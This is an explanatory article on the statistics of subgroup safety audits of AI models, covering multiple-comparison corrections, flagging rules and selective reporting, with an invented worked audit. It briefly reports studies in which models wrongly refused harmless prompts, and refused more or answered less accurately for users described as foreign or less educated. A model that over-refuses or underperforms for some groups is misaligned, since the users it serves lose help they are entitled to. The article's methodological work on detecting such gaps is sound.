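# Multiple comparisons and selective reporting in subgroup safety audits of frontier AI models

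## What a subgroup safety audit measures and what a flag-only report shows

A subgroup safety audit compares how often an AI model behaves badly for different sets of users or prompts. Auditors send the model a large batch of prompts, grade each response, and break the results down by language, topic, or a demographic trait such as age or gender. They are looking for groups that the model serves worse than its average suggests. For instance, a chatbot may reliably refuse an English request for help with a violent crime but answer the same request in Kiswahili.

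Crossing languages with topics can quickly produce a hundred comparisons, and some of them will show large gaps by chance alone. Auditors and makers of audit software therefore often report only the gaps that pass a statistical test or exceed a size threshold. This filters out much of the noise, but it also hides real gaps that narrowly miss the cutoff, so readers cannot tell them apart from no gap at all.

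### What auditors grade

The most obvious thing for a subgroup safety audit to measure is unsafe answers to harmful requests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by government AI institutes, including those of Singapore, Japan and the UK. The institutes put prompts from five harm categories, in ten languages, to two open-weight models (models that anyone can download), and human annotators judged whether each response was acceptable. Averaged over categories, acceptability in every language was within about 10 to 15% of English. But on jailbreaks, which are prompts built to trick a model out of its safeguards, acceptability in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili fell to around 50% for at least one of the models, a drop that the language averages don't show. Contrary to expectation, English did worse than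 the best of the other languages on privacy prompts, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

A model that refuses everything never gives an unsafe answer, so auditors also count wrongful refusals of harmless requests. These refusals can also vary widely by language. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports them by language for three openly released models. Olmo refused 47.9% of the harmless prompts in Czech and 6.5% in Amharic. Llama refused 11.3% in Czech and 25.0% in Amharic, so one model's results by language are a poor guide to another's.

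Unequal quality of help is harder to measure than unsafe answers or wrongful refusals, where each response either fails or does not. It needs its own measure, often a score along a scale. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short user biography before multiple-choice questions and changed only the biography. Claude Opus, which Anthropic has since replaced, refused almost 11% of questions when the user was a foreigner with little education, against 3.61% with no biography. All three models they tested also answered less accurately on one of the two question sets when the biography described a less educated user. A refusal count can miss unequal quality altogether. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) varied the user's identity in requests for career advice and found that GPT-4 and LLaMA gave everyone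 access, but the quality of the interaction differed systematically by identity.

Whether a response counts as a failure also depends on the grader. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark in 12 South Asian languages, sorted responses as safe (50.5%), unsafe (18.7%), refusal (18.4%) or ambiguous (12.4%). An auditor who counted ambiguous responses as failures along with unsafe ones would report a failure rate of 31.1% instead of 18.7%. When an AI model does the grading, its error rate may differ by language. In the institutes' exercise, the AI judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese responses, and on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages. A grader that makes more errors in one language can create a false gap between languages or hide a real one.

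### The arithmetic of a single cell

A cell is one subgroup crossed with one topic, such as Hindi prompts about self-harm. If a model gives unsafe answers to 25 of 500 such prompts, the cell's failure rate is 5%.

The disparity is the distance between that rate and a reference rate, which might be the model's average or its rate in English. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, write it as

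ε(G) = E[L | G] − θ

where G is the group, L is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, E[L | G] is the group's true failure rate and θ is the reference. If the reference is 3%, the estimated disparity is 5 − 3 = 2 percentage points.

The 5% rate is an estimate, since another 500 prompts of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different count. The standard error measures how much the estimated rate would typically vary from one such batch to the next. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) for a rate p̂ from n independent prompts. Here it is √(0.05 × 0.95/500), or 0.97 percentage points.

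A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. Here the estimate is 5% and the margin is 1.9 percentage points, so the interval runs from 3.1% to 6.9%. Over many repeated samples, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true rate. The data in this cell are compatible with almost no gap and also with a failure rate more than twice the reference rate.

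The p-value is the probability that 500 prompts would yield 25 or more failures if the cell had no gap and its true failure rate were 3%. Adding up the binomial probabilities for 25, 26, 27 and so on gives about 0.010. People often misread this as the probability that there is no gap.

Power is the probability that a test flags a real disparity of a given size. Suppose an auditor runs 500 prompts per cell, compares each cell with a 3% reference rate, and flags any cell whose p-value is at most 0.05. A cell then needs at least 23 failures to be flagged. That happens only about 28% of the time if the cell's true failure rate is 4%, but more than 90% of the time if it is 6%. So the absence of a flag is decent evidence against a 6% failure rate and very weak evidence against 4%.

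These calculations treat the reference as exact, but the auditor often has to estimate it too, say from 15 failures in 500 English prompts. The standard errors then combine as √(SE₁² + SE₂²), the standard error of the gap rises to 1.24 points, and the interval for the gap runs from −0.4 to +4.4 points, so the same 25 failures no longer rule out a gap of zero. If the Hindi prompts are translations of the English ones, the auditor can regain some precision by comparing the two versions prompt by prompt, provided that the same prompts tend to be hard in both languages. Pooling translations as though they were independent can understate the standard error. Miller found that for MGSM, a set of mathematics questions translated into many languages, the correct standard error was 1.88 times the naive one.

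### Three forms of flag-only report

The dashboard with a list of alarms is the most familiar form. Giskard's *Tabular & NLP Detectors*, a legacy manual page for that company's model-testing software, describes a scanner that compares each slice of the data with the whole and reports an issue only where the deviation exceeds a threshold, by default 0.05. A sample scan, Giskard's *8 issues detected*, shows the result. Swapping religious terms in a text changed the model's prediction in 6 of 85 samples, and swapping gendered terms changed it in 21 of 418. Six events are thin evidence: by the formula above, the interval runs from about 1.6% to 12.5%. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, used a similar form in its monitoring service, which, according to AWS's *Bias Drift Violations*, writes the violations it detects to a file. (AWS closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026, as AWS's *CloudWatch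 Metrics for Bias Drift Analysis* notes, though existing customers keep it.)

A flag-only report omits the comparisons that raised no flag, including those that fell just short of the threshold. It often omits how many there were, so readers can't judge how many flags chance alone would have produced. mattbit (2023), a contributor to Giskard's code, wrote in *More rigorous evaluation of significance of performance metrics* that testing many slices without accounting for selection could lead to many false positives. Giskard's scanner later gained an optional statistical correction, which is off by default. Tools that search for poorly performing slices further increase the number of unreported comparisons. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) lists several, including SliceFinder, which searches for combinations of features with high error.

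Research papers more often use a table that includes only the significant rows. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), which audits model-written explanations across social groups, corrects its p-values for the number of tests and reports as findings only the results that remain significant. This careful practice deals with the worst fault of the alarm list, but dropping a row removes the estimate along with the test result. In the Hindi example, a cell with 23 failures would stay in the table and a cell with 22 would be dropped. Readers also can't distinguish a cell that the auditor measured precisely and found normal from one with so few prompts that its failure rate could be almost anything.

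The last form of report gives one failure rate pooled over all languages and topics, then names a few areas in the text. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 takes this form, with a single rate of harmless responses across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Such a report omits the results for nearly every combination of language and topic, and it need not follow any stated rule for choosing which areas to mention. The pooled rate barely reflects failures in any one combination. If all 112 were the same size, one could go from never failing to always failing and the pooled rate would change by only 0.9 percentage points.

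### An invented audit with known answers

No real auditor knows the true failure rates, so nobody can count the mistakes in a real flag-only report. The example below is an invented audit whose true failure rates are known, and its figures do not describe any actual model.

An auditor tests a model in 7 languages on 16 topics, which makes 112 cells. Each cell holds 500 prompts, for 56,000 graded responses in all. The reference failure rate is 3%, and the auditor knows it exactly. Grading is free of error and prompts fail independently of one another, two simplifications that flatter the auditor. The true rates, which the auditor cannot see, are these:

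| Number of cells | True failure rate | True disparity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | none |
| 8 | 5% | 2 percentage points |
| 4 | 8% | 5 percentage points |

A filter can wrongly flag one of the 100 ordinary cells (a Type I error) or miss one of the 12 cells that do fail more often (a Type II error). For a fixed number of prompts, a stricter threshold produces fewer false flags but misses more real gaps.

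In exploratory research it makes sense to worry mainly about false flags, because other people follow up published findings and a false one wastes their time. A later study can still find an effect that misses the cut-off, and nobody is relying on its absence in the meantime.

Developers rely on safety audits and release a model in a language if they see no flag against it. If the audit missed a cell with an 8% failure rate, every thousand prompts of that kind produce 50 more failures than the reference rate would. Checking a false flag, by comparison, takes the auditor another few hundred prompts. An unreported gap is also less likely to get repaired, because people have no reason to act on a gap they haven't seen. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that making disparities visible can itself help correct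 them. They point to predictive policing systems that were suspended or substantially changed after audits exposed racial disparities, but acknowledge that disclosure does not guarantee accountability.

Drug regulators settled on a similar ranking some time ago. The clinical-trial statistics guidance published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows p-values as a "flagging device" across a large number of safety measurements. According to the guidance, adjusting for the number of tests is appropriate, but "the Type II error is usually of more concern". It also calls for investigators to report all adverse events, so the flags supplement a full account. Cherian and Candès likewise regard a false flag as less serious than a false certificate of fairness, and they hold certificates to a stricter statistical standard. When readers of a flag-only report take an unflagged cell for a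 cleared one, each missed gap is in effect a false certificate, issued without any certification test.

Whether a missed gap or a false flag is worse depends on what happens after a flag. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) separates early screening, where a missed disparity may do more harm than an extra warning, from a formal declaration that a model has exceeded its tolerance, where a mistake can have substantial regulatory and organisational consequences. False flags can also hurt users. A developer who responds to a spurious gap in Hindi by making the model more cautious in Hindi may make it refuse harmless requests from Hindi speakers, which would create a real disparity. When a flag leads only to a retest, though, missed gaps are the larger worry.

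## Choosing the groups, the metric and the flagging rule before looking at the data

In the invented audit, the groups, reference rate and test were given. A real auditor has to choose them, and those choices affect which cells are flagged. An auditor who chooses after seeing the results can, in good faith, pick the version that shows the largest or smallest gap.

### How a user's group enters the test

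A language model has no information that a user is 70 years old or grew up in Lagos unless something in the input indicates it, so the auditor has to supply a cue. The audit then measures the model's response to that cue, and any conclusion about the group requires a further inference.

Prompt language is the most direct cue. Someone who writes in Hindi gets the model's Hindi behaviour, and the auditor doesn't have to guess anyone's identity. But the result applies only to Hindi prompts, and many Hindi speakers write to chatbots in English. If the Hindi translation of a request is clumsier or milder than the English original, part of the gap between the two results comes from the translation. Prompts written by native speakers avoid this problem, but they don't match the English set one for one.

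Dialect is harder to test because somebody has to write the prompts in it. In *Prompt Fairness*, Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025) had a LLaMA model rephrase questions as if a white woman, a white man, a Black woman or a Black man had asked them. A second model then predicted people's income range, and was right 60% of the time on the phrasings meant to sound like a Black woman and 70 to 75% of the time on the others. Phrasing alone may well change a model's accuracy. But LLaMA wrote these prompts, and its imitation of a Black woman's writing could be a caricature. An auditor testing dialect needs text from people who speak it.

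Names are easy to swap while everything else in the prompt stays the same, but a name carries several signals at once. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) lists cultural background, perceived social class and how often the name occurs in the training data. A gap in results between two names could come from any of these. Names are also poor cues for age, education or disability.

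A stated identity, like the short biographies that Poole-Dayan and colleagues used, makes clear which group the auditor means. However, few real users introduce themselves that way, and an explicit label may provoke stereotypes that a name would not. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five open models play characters from 15 groups, introduced sometimes by name ("Ms. Garcia") and sometimes by label ("a Hispanic woman"). Names led to less stereotyped text and smaller differences between groups than labels did. The models were playing characters, so the result may not fully apply when they answer users. Still, two careful auditors could plausibly report different gaps for the same model and group because one used names and the other labels.

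The remaining option is to take real material and infer which groups the people in it belong to. *SONIC-O1* (Radwan, Emmanouilidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with 231 YouTube videos, testing how well models summarise a video, answer questions about it and locate events in time. An AI model drafted labels for the race, gender and age of the people on screen, and human annotators checked and corrected them. The labels record how people look and sound to others, which may differ from how they identify. The benchmark doesn't hold topic, accent, background noise or video quality constant, so these vary along with the group.

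Differences in the make-up of groups can reverse a conclusion. In *FairTest*, Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015) reanalysed data on graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted 32% of the women in the data and 48% of the men, yet the only department with a significant gap favoured women. An auditor who compares all Hindi traffic with all English traffic risks the same mistake if Hindi users ask more often about the topics on which the model fails most.

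Real traffic can reveal gaps that arise because groups ask for different things or ask in different ways, which a name swap will miss. For example, the office retailer Staples once set its online prices by the customer's distance from a rival's store, and poorer customers tended to live farther away. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an experiment with fake profiles that differed only in income would have found no price difference. Before choosing a cue, the auditor should decide whether the audit is about how the model reacts to identity, which a swapped cue tests, or about whether groups end up with different service, which real traffic tests.

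### The reference rate

The overall average is the simplest of the three common reference rates, but it includes the group under test. If six languages of equal size fail 3% of the time and a seventh fails 8% of the time, the average is 3.7%. The seventh language is then 4.3 points above the reference rate, although it is 5 points above the other six languages.

Using a chosen group as the reference, usually English, avoids this, but chance variation in that group's results then affects every comparison. If English happens to produce 10 failures in 500 prompts where 15 would be typical, every other language looks a percentage point worse by comparison. English also may not be the best-served language, as the government institutes found with privacy prompts.

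The best-performing group is an attractive standard because a model that does this well for one group might be able to do so for all. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), a widely known toolkit for bias audits, allows three kinds of reference group: the largest, a historically favoured one, or the one with the lowest value of the metric. Auditors can name the first two in advance, but they can only identify the third from the results, and choosing it that way builds in a gap between it and the other groups.

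Suppose an auditor tests a model on one topic in seven languages, with 500 prompts per language, and the true failure rate is 3% in all seven. By chance alone, the lowest observed rate will be about 2.0% on average and the highest about 4.1%. An auditor who compares the worst language with the best will therefore report a gap of about 2 percentage points, or a doubling of the failure rate, even though the model treats all seven languages identically. A typical language among the other six will still look 1.2 points worse than the best. This spurious gap grows with more groups or fewer prompts per group.

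The abstract of SONIC-O1 reports accuracy gaps of up to 21.4 percentage points across demographic groups on the event-timing task. The largest gap is between the best and worst of six racial groups for one model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, which located 40.9% of events correctly in videos with Indigenous participants and 19.5% in videos with Black participants. The published percentages for the Indigenous group are consistent with a sample of about 88 questions. A sample that small gives a 95% interval of roughly 31% to 51% around the 40.9%, and the interval should be wider still because several questions come from the same video. The gap may be real, but part of its size comes from choosing the most extreme of fifteen possible pairs.

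An auditor can use the best group as a baseline in two valid ways. One is to pick the group from an earlier round of data and measure the gap on new data. The other is to simulate many audits in which all groups share one failure rate, record the best-to-worst gap in each, and check whether the observed gap is unusually large compared with the simulated gaps.

### Difference or ratio

After choosing a reference, the auditor can compare the two rates by subtracting or dividing them. Much fairness software divides, a practice that comes from US employment law. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the ratio is 0.70, which is below the threshold. Hiring 42% of the women would raise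 the ratio to 0.84, which is above it. New York City's audit law for hiring software also uses ratios to the most-selected group.

The four-fifths rule has less legal authority than its popularity in software suggests. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, explain that failing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find discrimination. Courts give more weight to significance tests, and the rule is mainly useful outside court, to regulators with limited resources. Regulators may soon stop using it too. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes a proposal by the US agency for workplace discrimination to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, probably the ones that contain the rule.

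The more serious problem for a safety audit is that safe-response rates are near 100%, so their ratio stays close to 1 even when failure rates differ widely. Suppose a model responds safely to 99% of harmful prompts in English and 97% in Hindi. The ratio is 0.97/0.99, or 0.98, and the model easily passes the 0.8 threshold. But the failure rates are 1% and 3%, so Hindi prompts draw unsafe answers three times as often. The rule was made for hiring, where selection rates are often well below 100% and a ratio of 0.8 is a noticeable gap. In a safety audit, any model that is safe at least 80% of the time for every group will pass, even if one group has a failure rate of 0.1% and another has a rate of 20%, two hundred times as high.

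Watkins and colleagues make the general point that swapping the good outcome for the bad one turns the ratio into a different metric. Auditors who want a ratio should therefore take it of failure rates. That ratio has its own weakness, which is that it becomes unstable when failures are rare. Its standard error, on the logarithmic scale, is

√((1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of prompts. With 15 failures in 500 Hindi prompts and 5 in 500 English ones, the ratio is 3 and its 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 8.2. With 3 failures and 1, the ratio is still 3, but the interval runs from 0.3 to 29. With no failures in English there is no ratio at all.

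The difference between two failure rates is more stable than their ratio and translates directly into a number of extra failures, but it can obscure large relative increases when rates are small. A rise from 0.1% to 0.4% is only 0.3 points, yet a fourfold rise in help with a biological weapon would matter a great deal. The difference is the better basis for a flag in most cells, with the ratio reserved for topics where any failure is grave. Whichever measure the auditor picks, readers need both underlying rates, because they can compute either measure from the rates but can't recover the rates from one measure alone.

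The auditor also has to decide which failures to count. According to Saleiro and colleagues, false positives matter most when a system's interventions could hurt people, and false negatives matter most when it provides help. For a chatbot, the equivalent choice is between unsafe answers and wrongful refusals. An audit should keep separate rates for the two, because a model that is more cautious in one language can give fewer unsafe answers and more wrongful refusals in that language, and a combined rate could hide both differences.

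### A significance test, a size threshold or both

A flagging rule can demand that a gap be statistically significant, that it be large, or both. The Aequitas criterion uses size alone. A group passes if

τ ≤ (group's rate ÷ reference group's rate) ≤ 1/τ

and the example value of τ is 0.8, which gives a band from 0.8 to 1.25. Saleiro and colleagues apply such ratios to error rates as well as to selection rates. The criterion takes no account of sample size, so a group of 50 and a group of 50,000 face the same band.

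A test alone has the opposite fault. With 100,000 prompts per cell, a failure rate of 3.2% against a reference of 3% gives a p-value of about 0.0001, though almost nobody would care about a gap of 0.2 points. With 500 prompts, a gap must be at least 1.6 points to reach significance. In effect, the number of prompts determines how large a gap must be to raise a flag, and the auditor may never have considered what that minimum gap is.

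This is the case for combining the two, as Radwan and colleagues do in an appendix. They compare groups with the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the scores from both groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. They require at least 100 results per group and treat a difference as meaningful only if the effect size, a rank correlation r, is at least 0.1 in either direction. The value of r is the probability that a random member of one group outscores a random member of the other, minus the probability of the reverse.

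Under this rule, one gap stands out. All eight models summarised videos with Black participants less well than videos with Asian participants (r between 0.19 and 0.36), and for five of the eight the gap persisted within topics. On event timing, most of the racial differences were significant but fell below 0.1, so the appendix classes them as negligible. The rule protects readers only if it also applies to headline figures, but the 21.4% in the abstract comes from event timing, and the Indigenous group in that comparison appears to be smaller than the appendix's own minimum.

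A safety auditor also cannot use the 0.1 threshold unchanged. When each result is a pass or a failure, r equals the difference between the two failure rates, so r = 0.1 means a gap of 10 percentage points. That threshold is reasonable for a benchmark on which models succeed a quarter of the time, but with a reference failure rate of 3%, it would exclude every cell that fails less than 13% of the time.

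The table shows how much the number of flagged cells in the invented audit depends on the rule. It gives the average number that each rule would flag, counting only gaps in the harmful direction.

| Flagging rule | Of 100 ordinary cells (3%) | Of 8 cells at 5% | Of 4 cells at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-response rate below four-fifths of the reference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure rate more than 1.25 times the reference | 17.7 | 7.3 | 4.0 |
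| p-value at most 0.05 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| p-value at most 0.05 and gap of at least 2 points | 1.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| p-value at most 0.05 and gap of at least 10 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows apply the same 80% rule to the same data. The rule finds nothing when it is applied to safe responses, but produces more false flags than true ones when it is applied to failures. The rule in the fourth row looks like the best compromise, although it catches only about half of the cells whose true gap is exactly 2 points, because chance pushes the estimate below the true value about as often as above it. An auditor who wants to catch 2-point gaps reliably has to set the threshold below 2 points or run more prompts.

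FairTest, an early tool for finding unfair treatment in software, combines a significance test with a ranking by effect size. It splits users into ever narrower subpopulations to find those with the strongest link between a protected trait and an outcome, then tests each one on held-out data. By default it discards any whose p-value, corrected for the number of tests, is above 0.05. It ranks the rest by the lower end of the confidence interval for the effect, so that a large but uncertain effect doesn't come first. It also leaves out any subpopulation whose effect is no stronger than that of the larger groups containing it.

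For each entry that remains in the report, the developer sees the number of people, the p-value, the confidence interval and a table of raw counts. In a simulation of the Staples pricing scheme, about 6% of both lower-income and higher-income customers got the high price overall, but among white Californians, 8% of lower-income and 4% of higher-income customers did. The tool found 224 candidate subpopulations, of which 100 were significant, but the report listed only 21 of the 100. Removing overlapping entries makes a report easier to read, but it is another reason a group may be missing.

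### Gaps that can never be zero

Some audits define a disparity as an absolute difference, which counts a gap against women the same as a gap against men. Without the sign, chance differences no longer cancel out. Suppose an auditor randomly splits 500 Hindi prompts into two halves of 250, and the true failure rate is 3%. Over many splits, the signed difference between the halves averages zero, but the absolute difference averages 1.2 percentage points. Given enough data, a test of whether the absolute difference exceeds zero will therefore come out positive even when the groups don't differ.

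This problem affects Veldanda's study of how five language models explain decisions. Veldanda wrote 80 scenarios, such as a job rejection, and changed only the person's demographic cue, usually a name. For each of the 400 resulting pairs of explanations, he took the absolute difference on eight measures, including length, sentiment and reading level, and tested whether the median difference on each measure was above zero. All eight medians were significantly above zero, with corrected p-values below 10⁻⁶².

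The Wilcoxon signed-rank test that Veldanda used measures the imbalance between positive and negative values, but it was applied to absolute differences, which are never negative. When all 400 differences are positive, the test returns p = 1.4 × 10⁻⁶⁷ whatever their size. The study's correction for multiple tests doubles that value when four of eight results tie for smallest, which gives 2.7 × 10⁻⁶⁷, the figure in the paper for sentiment, reading level and variety of vocabulary. So the p-values show that the two explanations in a pair were seldom identical, which would be true of almost any two texts.

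The effect sizes don't strengthen the result. Veldanda divides the mean absolute difference by its standard deviation and calls values of 0.8 or more large. Pure noise with a bell-shaped distribution scores 1.32 on this measure, and the study's eight values run from 0.46 to 0.86. The failed remedy isn't evidence of deep-seated bias either. Telling the model Qwen3 32B to ignore personal characteristics moved the average gap in length from 74 words to 101, which was not a significant change. Veldanda suggests that such gaps may be rooted in training. A simpler possibility is that much of the gap had nothing to do with the person's group, so an instruction about groups could not shrink it.

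The study has better evidence in a table of signed differences. Of the 25 comparisons there, four were significant at the 0.05 level, which is far short of eight out of eight but more than the one or two expected by chance alone. Explanations for women were 17 words longer on average than those for men and gave more reasons. Explanations for Muslims gave fewer reasons than those for Christians, though this rests on only 40 pairs. These differences are worth following up.

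A same-group baseline would show how much of the absolute difference is noise. For each scenario, the auditor generates explanations for several names from each group; Lutz and colleagues used ten. The auditor then computes the average absolute difference between names from different groups and the average between names from the same group, say Emily and Claire. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the part that group membership can explain. The result can be negative, and it averages zero if group has no effect on the model's explanations, so an ordinary test works again. Ten names for each of two groups, in 80 scenarios and five models, would take 8,000 responses, which is affordable. Running the same prompt twice would not give a usable baseline, because Veldanda set the models to their least random mode, in which a repeated prompt gives nearly the same text, and the baseline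 would be far too low.

Distances between whole distributions of answers have the same property, since they can't go below zero either. Zhong and colleagues use such distances to compare groups, and they also report how much answers vary among phrasings within one group. That is a step towards a baseline, but the two figures are on different scales, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Their remedy, a majority vote over several phrasings, cut the largest distance on one dataset from 0.16 to about 0.09. Voting would also reduce random variation, so the drop doesn't show that the original distance reflected a difference between groups.

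### What the written plan must fix

A plan protects an audit only if someone else could follow it and reach the same flags. For the invented audit, the plan would list the 7 languages and 16 topics, give the source of the prompts and how they are translated, and set the number of prompts per cell at 500. It would specify who or what grades the responses and whether an ambiguous response counts as a failure, which matters a great deal in *IndicSafe*. It would also specify how to handle prompts that return an error, because dropping them can change a rate, just as regrading them can.

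The plan then specifies the reference rate and its source, whether gaps are measured as differences or ratios, and how large a gap must be to be flagged. It treats unsafe answers and wrongful refusals as separate outcomes. It also specifies the statistical test, whether the test looks for gaps in one direction or both, and the smallest sample on which a cell may be judged. The plan also has to define the family, which is the full set of comparisons covered by the correction for multiple comparisons. If software will search for the worst subgroup, the auditor can't list the groups beforehand, so the plan fixes the search procedure and sets aside fresh data to check whatever it finds.

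The plan should also limit the number of looks at the data. FairTest enforces such a limit by having the developer declare the number of rounds of investigation in advance and reserving a separate portion of the data for each. The drawback is that more rounds leave less data for each one. In the Staples simulation, the tool reported 21 subpopulations with one round planned, 15 with two and 13 with three, although the most affected subpopulation stayed the same.

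Finally, the auditor states in the plan what will follow a flag, such as a retest on 500 new prompts, and which results they will publish regardless of the outcome. If the plan needs to change, for example because the grader is useless in Kiswahili or half the prompts on one topic are duplicates, the auditor should make the change, date it, give the reason and publish the results under both the original rule and the new one. Unplanned comparisons can still be worth reporting if they are labelled exploratory, but they need to be tested on new data before anyone treats them as findings.

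## Correcting for the number of comparisons

Suppose a model's true failure rate is 3% for every language and topic, in all 112 cells of the invented audit. An auditor who tests each cell at the 5% level should expect 112 × 0.05 = 5.6 false flags. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹¹², or 99.7%. A flag-only report would typically list five or six cells and omit the rest, so its readers could not tell that the model has no gaps.

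Correcting for multiple comparisons means making each test stricter to allow for the number of tests. Some corrections limit the chance of any false flag, and others limit the share of flags that are false.

### Limiting the chance of any false flag

The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate α that the auditor will accept by the number of tests m, and flags a cell only if

p ≤ α/m

With α = 0.05 and 112 cells, the cutoff is 0.00045. The familywise error rate, the probability of at least one false flag, is then at most 5%. This is because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, which here is at most 112 × 0.05/112 = 0.05. The bound holds regardless of how the tests are related or how many of the other cells have real gaps.

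Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and never flags fewer cells:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ to p₍ₘ₎.
2. Compare p₍₁₎ with α/m, p₍₂₎ with α/(m − 1), and in general p₍ᵢ₎ with α/(m − i + 1).
3. Stop at the first p-value above its cutoff, and flag every cell before it.

In a large audit, Holm's method improves only slightly on Bonferroni. After six flags among 112 cells, its cutoff has risen from 0.00045 to 0.00047.

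### Limiting the share of false flags

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that a single false flag often matters less than the proportion of flags that are false. One error among two flags makes a report useless, while one among fifty is a nuisance. They defined the false discovery rate as

FDR = E[V/R], counting V/R as 0 when R = 0

where R is the number of flags and V the number of false ones. Their procedure keeps this rate at or below a chosen level q:

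1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank i for which p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i/m) × q.
3. Flag the cells at that rank and every lower one, even if some of them missed their own cutoff along the way.

If the tests are independent, the false discovery rate is at most q × m₀/m, where m₀ is the number of cells with no gap. When no cell has a gap, every flag is false, so the false discovery rate equals the familywise error rate.

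The table works through eight invented p-values with q = 0.05.

| Rank i | p-value | Cutoff (i/8 × 0.05) | At or below the cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | yes |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.0125 | yes |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.01875 | no |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.025 | yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.03125 | no |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.0375 | no |
| 7 | 0.46 | 0.04375 | no |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.05 | no |

The largest rank with a "yes" is 4, so the procedure flags four cells, including the one at rank 3. Without a correction, an auditor would flag five. Holm's procedure at 5% flags two, because 0.007 is below 0.05/7 but 0.020 is above 0.05/6. Bonferroni flags one.

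The choice of correction can change which results count as significant. Benjamini and Hochberg give an example with 15 comparisons from a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients. Bonferroni at 5% leaves three significant results, on allergic reactions and bleeding. Only their false discovery rate procedure also counts the difference in hospital deaths (p = 0.0095) as significant.

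Cherian and Candès recommend the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for deciding which groups to flag in fairness audits. They applied it to data on 6,781 people from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They tested whether each group's false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above the average, so a flag indicated a gap large enough to matter. They set the false discovery rate at 10%. Earlier work had found a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. Among Black defendants, the procedure flagged only the younger ones, and it also flagged nearly every other group under 25.

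### The invented audit under three rules

The next table shows the results of applying three rules to the invented audit, where 12 of the 112 cells have real gaps. Each cell gets a one-sided normal test, which divides its estimated gap by 0.76 percentage points, the standard error of a cell with a true rate of 3%. The figures are approximate averages over many repetitions of the audit, assuming the estimated rates are normally distributed.

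| Rule | Flags | False flags | 2-point gaps caught (of 8) | 5-point gaps caught (of 4) | Real gaps missed (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, p ≤ 0.05 | 15 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% | 9 | 1 | 4 to 5 | 4 | 3 to 4 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 6 | almost none | 2 | 4 | 6 |

All three rules nearly always flag the cells that fail 8% of the time, but correction makes the auditor miss more of the 2-point gaps. Bonferroni flags a cell only if its estimated gap is at least 2.5 points, so a cell with a true gap of 2 points is flagged only when chance raises the estimate by at least half a point, which happens 29% of the time.

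If a flag leads only to a retest, the uncorrected list is worth using. Compared with Benjamini-Hochberg, it finds one or two more real gaps and requires about four extra retests of cells that have no gap, or 2,000 prompts in total. If the auditor publishes the flags without retesting them, a list that is one-third false will mislead people, so some correction is necessary.

When failures are rare, the normal test understates how often chance produces a high count. It gives 28 failures in 500 prompts a p-value of 0.0003, which passes the Bonferroni cutoff. The exact binomial probability of 28 or more failures is 0.0014, over four times as high. An auditor who applied Bonferroni to normal p-values here would have a familywise error rate of about 13% instead of 5%. With exact tests, a cell needs 30 failures to pass Bonferroni, and the three rules flag about 13, 8 and 5 cells.

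### When every language gets the same prompts

The 99.7% chance of a false flag was calculated for independent tests. But many audits translate one set of prompts into every language, and a jailbreak that works in Hindi will often work in Korean too. If the auditor happens to draw an unusually hard set of prompts on one topic, the failure counts rise in all seven languages.

In the extreme case, the seven languages always fail on the same prompts, so there are really only 16 separate tests. With no real gaps, the expected number of false flags at the 5% level is still 5.6, but the chance of at least one falls to 56%. The false flags then come in groups of seven, and a reader who sees one topic flagged in seven languages may well mistake one piece of evidence for seven.

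Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate under any dependence between tests, though dependence makes them stricter than necessary. For the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the kind of dependence matters. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, proved that it still controls the false discovery rate under a form of positive dependence. This covers one-sided normal tests whose correlations are zero or positive, and comparisons of several groups with a single control, such as several languages with English. Cherian and Candès showed that pass-or-fail outcomes also meet the condition when groups overlap, as long as the auditor knows the reference rate in advance.

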